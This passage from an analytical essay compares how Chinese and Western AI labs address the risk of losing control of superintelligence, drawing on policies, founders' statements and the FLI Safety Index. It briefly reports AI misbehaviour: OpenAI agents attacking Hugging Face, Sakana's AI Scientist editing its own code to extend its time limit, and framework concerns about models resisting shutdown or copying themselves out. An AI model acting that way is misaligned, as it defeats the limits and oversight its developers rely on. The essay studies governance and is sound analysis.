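| September 2025 | Framework, second version | AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence; developers and users should prevent loss of control |
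| February 2026 | Zeng in People's Daily | Superintelligence might escape control, so it is better to slow down |
| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents | Agents pose a risk of "operational loss of control" |
| July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | AI should always be under human control |
| September 2026 | Framework, 2026 update | AI can increasingly act for people, affect the physical world and deceive |
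| 30 September 2026 | Zeng in Study Times, a newspaper for Party officials | Nobody should build superintelligence until it is controllable |
| 16 November 2026 | Qiushi | In an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival |

According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the 2025 framework was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Sacks also describes a September 2026 report, linked to the same regulator, that covers catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. A founder who wanted an official precedent for raising the subject could have quoted any of these.

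Sheehan says a November article in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the article may reflect only the journal's own view, and it didn't call for a slowdown. The Chinese term translated as "intelligence explosion" can also mean something looser, like a burst of intelligence.

Other Party writers had been much calmer that summer. Yang Jianlei, writing in a June 2026 issue of the Party journal Red Flag Manuscript that carried the feature *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, treated panic about machines replacing people as confusion that needed clearing up. In *让技术永远成为人的工具*, published in Qiushi in July, Wen Ping (2026) argued that AI is a tool. Wen worried that people might surrender their judgement to algorithms, not that the algorithms might seize power. Eight days later, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents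 had attacked Hugging Face, Zhong described loss of control as a real risk in a commentary on Qiushi's website, explaining Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips and citing Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely.

So the subject wasn't forbidden, but the Party hadn't settled on one view of it. At the end of November, *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, in Global Times, dismissed an American prediction that China would soon panic about AI. A cautious founder reading the Party press that month could have found support both for raising the alarm and for dismissing it.

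#### Did the labs follow?

The labs barely followed the framework. The companies' domestic safety commitments, which came three months after the first version, didn't focus on red lines. After the second version, in September 2025, DeepSeek's next public warning was about unemployment. In more than two years of official language about AI competing with humans for control, no founder used similar language about his own company's plans. This is evidence against a simple version of the political caution explanation, in which labs wait for permission and then talk.

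Political caution may still explain the silence. Permission for regulators and professors to discuss the subject may not extend to companies, and a founder might wait for Xi himself to raise it. Xi mentioned loss of control in July 2026. Tang and Tencent's Yao Shunyu gave their warnings in November, and DeepSeek published its policy on 3 December. This order is consistent with political caution, and nothing suggests that the communities grew in those months.

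The effect of Xi's speech is hard to isolate because much else changed at about the same time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that same month, and Chinese models came much closer to the American ones. An engineer who became worried in August might have been responding to Xi, to news of the attack or to the agent she was using. Yao's warning was about hacking and biology, not control, so better models explain it at least as well as the speech does.

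The Qiushi article is even harder to use as evidence, because DeepSeek published its policy only 17 days later. A company could write a speech that fast, but probably not a policy with risk tiers and conditions for releasing weights, so the work had most likely begun earlier. A binding rule can change what companies do within months, as one did in 2023, because they can't launch products until they comply. An essay in a theory journal sets no deadline, and its readers have to guess whether it signals a new policy, so it makes sense for them to wait and see what officials do next.

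It would be fairer to judge these explanations at the end of 2027. If the existential-risk communities were still tiny but founders had begun to describe how they would control a superintelligence, in language close to the Party's, that would be good evidence for political caution. If labs were filing many more tests with the regulator but still publishing nothing, regulation would look like the better explanation. If a Chinese lab had the world's best model and the Party was openly worried about human survival, but the lab's founder still said nothing about the danger, the rival explanations in this section would be hard to defend.

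## What do other labs, countries and causes show?

AI labs can be quiet about superintelligence even in countries that aren't ruled by a Communist Party. Mistral, in Paris, has no published plan for controlling very capable AI, and Meta's safety policy didn't have a section on losing control of AI until 2026. Meta published its policies after signing an international pledge and after California passed a law, so outside pressure can apparently substitute in part for an existential-risk community. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published red lines for loss of control. These cases rule out some simple explanations, but there are too few of them to show how much each cause matters.

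### Meta

For years Meta was the best example of a big American lab that wasn't worried about existential risk. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, argued against this concern more strongly than the leaders of other major AI companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers. In 2024 Zuckerberg put deception by AI among the "longer-term theoretical risks". He worried more that an untrustworthy government or company would have the strongest AI. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer, has much the same fear.

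In July 2025 Meta's Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter about giving everyone a superintelligence to help with their own goals. He wrote that the technology would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source. He did not name these concerns in the letter. Fortune (2025) took the letter to mean that Meta's AI might soon be too powerful to leave open. Like Alibaba's Eddie Wu, Zuckerberg said much more about building superintelligence than about controlling it.

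Meta's formal policies went further than its founder did. The company signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, promising to publish a safety framework in time for the Paris summit the following February. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates Meta's first framework to 3 February 2025, a week before the summit.

On 8 April 2026 Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control to the catastrophic risks already covered, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promises to publish a safety report with each frontier model it releases and to describe how the model should behave, including whether it accepts being shut down. Meta said in its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), that it had tested its Muse Spark model and found that it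 wasn't autonomous enough to pose a loss-of-control risk.

That is more than DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba had published by then. But the Future of Life Institute points out that Meta weakened its promises as it covered more risks. The old framework required Meta to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold, while the new one lets it continue "with mitigations". Meta also lists possibilities such as an AI acquiring resources or copying itself out of the company, but makes no binding commitment to assess or prevent them.

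Meta may have added its new section, on models that might evade their developer's control, because of a law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53, which requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks and covers such models. The law took effect in January 2026, and Meta added the section three months later.

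However, Meta had also changed its leadership in 2025. Alexandr Wang, the new chief AI officer, had co-written "Superintelligence Strategy" with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. A defender of the community explanation could say that the subject reached Meta through Wang. The February 2025 framework came before both Wang's arrival and the law, so it is better evidence that a public promise can get a lab to publish. But the Seoul pledge may have been enough to make Meta write a policy and apparently not enough to make it address loss of control, since that version had no section on it.

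The communities may also have helped create the outside pressure. Anthropic, the lab with the closest ties to them, publicly endorsed SB 53. By supporting such laws, people who fear superintelligence can influence even a company that would never hire them. In China, where such people can't easily campaign for laws, the pressure would probably have to come from the state.

Zuckerberg still seems to be worried about who owns the technology. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 he published another letter about AI, in which he called balance of power "the foundation of safety".

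### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has said that talk of AGI is "about creating God" and that, as an atheist, he doesn't believe in it. In February 2026 he told Le Monde that warnings about extreme risks were often "distraction tactics". He thinks some big companies exaggerate the danger to get regulations that would lock out smaller competitors.

The Future of Life Institute found no safety framework or strategy for existential risk at Mistral and ranked it last. Mistral replied that the institute's approach didn't suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

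Mistral, a French lab, has no public plan for superintelligence, so a lab can lack one without answering to the Chinese government. Mensch's suspicions also resemble Chinese reactions to Amodei, although America isn't trying to keep chips out of France. Some of the Chinese distrust may therefore come from competing with richer companies rather than from nationalism.

But Mensch explains in newspapers why he thinks the fear is misplaced, whereas Chinese founders rarely say publicly whether they agree with him. Political caution could still explain why they don't take either side.

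Mistral also shows that a pledge may not be enough. It signed at Seoul, as Meta did, but had not published a framework two years later. European law may eventually change that. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to setting up a safety framework that covers loss of control, and those who don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. But a company can set up a framework without publishing all of it, just as Chinese labs file test results that the public never sees.

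Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba also all give away model weights, as Meta did in the years when it was most dismissive of superintelligence risks. A company can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so it has a reason not to suggest that its next model might be uncontrollable. Meta became more willing to discuss such risks at about the time it decided to keep some of its models closed. Some of the Chinese labs' silence might therefore come from business strategy and have little to do with effective altruism or the Party.

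I doubt this explains most of it, because OpenAI's founders favoured openness in 2015 and still talked about the danger. Developers of open models also aren't especially secretive in general. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five open-weight developers scored better overall than the eight closed ones, though Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were in the bottom half.

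### South Korea and Japan

The South Korean internet company Naver has no obvious roots in either community, and its HyperCLOVA X models are well behind the frontier. It signed the commitments at the Seoul summit and published its AI Safety Framework a month later, in June 2024. The framework covers loss of control and misuse, and Naver addressed loss of control almost two years before Meta did. But South Korea was co-hosting the summit, which gave a Korean company more reason than Mistral had to keep its promise promptly.

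Sakana AI, in Tokyo, didn't sign the Seoul commitments. In August 2024 its researchers described the "AI Scientist", a system that ran machine learning experiments and wrote papers about them. When its experiments took too long, it sometimes edited its own code to extend the time limit, and the researchers recommended running it in a sandbox. Their account is much like what Chinese labs have disclosed about their agents, in that it describes a misbehaving program from an engineer's point of view and doesn't offer a plan for superintelligence.

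### xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI is a mixed case. Musk has been warning about AI for longer than almost anyone in the industry. He called it humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and told jurors in 2026 that it "could kill us all". Two of xAI's co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. If knowing and believing the arguments were enough to produce a good safety plan, xAI should have one of the best in the industry.

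The Future of Life Institute instead found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The institute's list of research relevant to extreme risks, which covers 2023 to May 2026, contains 46 items from Anthropic and none from xAI. xAI did publish a draft framework in February 2025 and a full one that August, with some numerical thresholds and a promise to shut a system down if necessary. But the institute's reviewers complained that xAI doesn't specify who would make that decision. When reporters asked about the previous edition of the Index, xAI replied "Legacy media lies", which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) thought was an automated response.

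This suggests that warnings and plans have different causes. A founder can come to fear superintelligence through friends and warn about it for a decade, but to produce a plan, a lab needs staff whose job is to write it and a boss who lets them slow things down. So if more Chinese founders had friends in these communities, we might hear more warnings from them but still not learn much about how they would control a superintelligence.

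Within Google, DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the biggest risk "could be missing out". They work under the same laws and have access to the same models, so neither politics nor the technology gap can explain the difference. Their different histories might explain it, but so might Pichai's responsibility for Google's advertising business.

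### Chinese institutions with foreign contacts

Zhang and colleagues describe a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025. The framework covers hacking, biological threats and loss of control, and sets two kinds of threshold. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs more protection and oversight before work on it continues. If it crosses a "red line", its developer may have to restrict further development or release. One red line for biology is making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework names tests for such abilities.

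This came 17 months before DeepSeek's policy, so Chinese politics didn't prevent an important institution from publishing red lines for loss of control. But the laboratory and Concordia wrote the framework as an example for other developers to adopt, and recommending red lines to an industry is easier than promising your own investors that you will obey them.

The laboratory has state backing and works with people who know the international field well. Other Chinese institutions help to separate the effects of the two. The industry ministry's think tank has state backing, and in November 2025 it reported that two of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen were high-risk, partly because of how easily amateurs could get complete code for an attack. So a state body can publish awkward results about famous companies, though these were about hacking. Concordia is not part of the state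 but has foreign contacts, and the model comparisons it publishes cover loss of control. Such contacts may influence which dangers an institution studies, while state backing provides money and some political protection.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has also had both contacts and state money, and Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton spoke at its 2023 conference. But it has produced much less safety research than Zhou Bowen's laboratory in Shanghai. Contacts and state money seem to help only when the person in charge wants to use them for safety research.

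Z.ai comes closest of any company to Shanghai AI Laboratory in its dealings with foreigners. The Future of Life Institute sent its survey to three Chinese developers, and only Z.ai answered. It said it had an internal strategy for existential risk but hadn't published it. It also said it monitors how its staff use its models, looks for unexpected behaviour from them, and keeps the logs for at least 30 days. We can't check any of this. If it's true, at least one Chinese lab has an unpublished plan and was willing to say so when asked. That supports the version of the community explanation in which labs need an audience that keeps asking.

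Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, also signed the institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. This position is stronger than Tang Jie's remark about human oversight, and Zhang's signature makes Z.ai less silent than its own publications suggest. The position is also hard to reconcile with the company's goal of building superintelligence. Signing a statement is easy, and less than a year later Z.ai announced its spending on self-training AI.

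DeepSeek may have had less choice about speaking publicly. The institute cites a January 2025 Reuters report that Beijing had told the company not to speak to the media without approval. Such an order would directly explain some of DeepSeek's silence, but the same government let Z.ai's chief executive sign an American petition.

### How much can these cases prove?

The table compares the cases. The entries on community ties and distance from the frontier are rough judgements. The legal column describes the situation in mid-2026, except for Naver and Sakana, where it describes the situation when the publications mentioned came out.

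| Developer | Community ties | Political system | Distance from the frontier | Legal duty to publish a safety framework | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind | Strong, weaker at DeepMind | Democracy | At it | Yes, in California | Warnings and detailed policies |
| Meta | Weak until 2025 | Democracy | Behind | Yes, in California | Policy since 2025; loss of control added in 2026 |
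| xAI | Strong through Musk | Democracy | Behind | Yes, in California | Founder's warnings, thin policy |
| Mistral | Weak | Democracy | Far behind | Unclear; the EU requires risk management | Dismisses the danger |
| Naver | Weak | Democracy | Far behind | No | Policy on loss of control in 2024 |
| Sakana AI | Weak | Democracy | Far behind | No | Report of an agent changing its own limits |
| Z.ai | Some contact | One-party state | Behind | No, but files with the regulator | Signed pledges; strategy unpublished |
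| DeepSeek | Weak | One-party state | Behind | No, but files with the regulator | Policy in December 2026 |
| Alibaba | Weak | One-party state | Behind | No, but files with the regulator | General principles |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Close contact | One-party state | Behind | No | Red lines for loss of control in 2025 |
| Beijing Academy of AI | Some contact | One-party state | Behind | No | Little safety research |

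A single case can refute a claim that a cause is always necessary or always sufficient. Mistral, a French lab, has no public plan, so Chinese politics isn't the only thing that can leave a lab without one. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published red lines, so Chinese politics doesn't always prevent a lab from doing so. Naver developed a policy on loss of control without strong ties to either community, and Musk's ties weren't enough to give xAI a convincing plan.

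But we can't use the table to measure how much of the silence is due to communities and how much to politics. The labs with the strongest ties to the communities are also at the frontier, in democracies, and subject to a law that makes them publish. To separate these causes, we would want a frontier lab with no ties or a leading Chinese company with strong ones, and neither exists. The rows also aren't independent, because labs copy each other's policies and hire each other's staff. With so few cases, adding two or three companies could change the pattern.

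### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published its latest scores in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to the survey. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six results. An A+ is worth 4.3 and an F is worth 0. The December scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

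| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
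| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | D- |

The three leaders average 2.32 in the July edition. Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. If Chinese politics were the main reason for low scores, we would expect a wider gap between those two groups. The big gap is between the three leaders and everyone else. That fits the community explanation, but it fits the technology gap just as well, since the leaders also have the most capable models. The 0.77 average also combines very different scores for Meta and Mistral.

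A lab can talk about superintelligence constantly and still have no convincing way to control it. The experts gave even the leaders no better than a D+ for existential safety, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the biggest companies have weakened key commitments.

The Index is better evidence of what Chinese companies publish than of how safe they are. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that keeps good practices private. This problem matters more in China, where labs send their test results to a regulator. The institute tried to compensate by giving the experts a summary of Chinese regulation for each area, and one of the seven experts, Zeng Yi, has inside knowledge of that system. Even so, the institute concluded that the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected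 the rules they work under rather than their own safety leadership.

The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, six months before DeepSeek's policy, and the Index doesn't cover Moonshot, MiniMax or Tencent. The institute also belongs to the movement whose influence is in question. It chose to grade existential safety, which it says the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address. That choice gives an advantage to companies that share its concerns. The institute doesn't seem to favour its supporters, though, since Musk was an early one and his company got an F.

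### How China came to care about climate change

China once treated climate change much as it now treats Western warnings about AI. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) recalls that China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988 but resisted binding limits on its emissions. It argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should pay more to fix it. Some Chinese commentators called climate change a "low-carbon conspiracy" to slow the country's development. The Global Times made a similar accusation when it called Anthropic's proposal a Cold War playbook.

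Chan thinks Chinese leaders changed their minds about climate change in the late 2000s, after they came to see it as a threat to China itself. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying its effects and reported in 2006 that worsening droughts were already threatening the country's food supply. In 2011 China made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan. Public denial of climate change then stopped, possibly because of censorship.

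China also wanted to import less oil and gas, so it might have built its solar panels without caring about the climate. Chan's best reply is that China is trying to move away from coal even though it has plenty of it. He concludes that Chinese policymakers could take the dangers of AI seriously without believing that superintelligence is near, provided they see the problem as China's own.

The state has begun to treat AI this way. Zhang and colleagues note that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi told the Politburo that China needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI. If climate is a good guide, labs will start to talk about the danger when it appears in state plans and budgets, even if China's effective altruism community has not grown.

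I think the comparison shows that this route is possible, but not that it's likely. Chan picked a case in which China came to share a foreign concern, and we would need to know how often it didn't. Foreign environmental charities could work in China much more freely before 2017, so the state may have had more help from outside communities than his account suggests. Chinese companies could also make money by selling solar panels and electric cars, whereas a company that holds back from building superintelligence has nothing to sell. The 2011 plan came 23 years after the climate panel was founded, which is much longer than many AI researchers expect to have.
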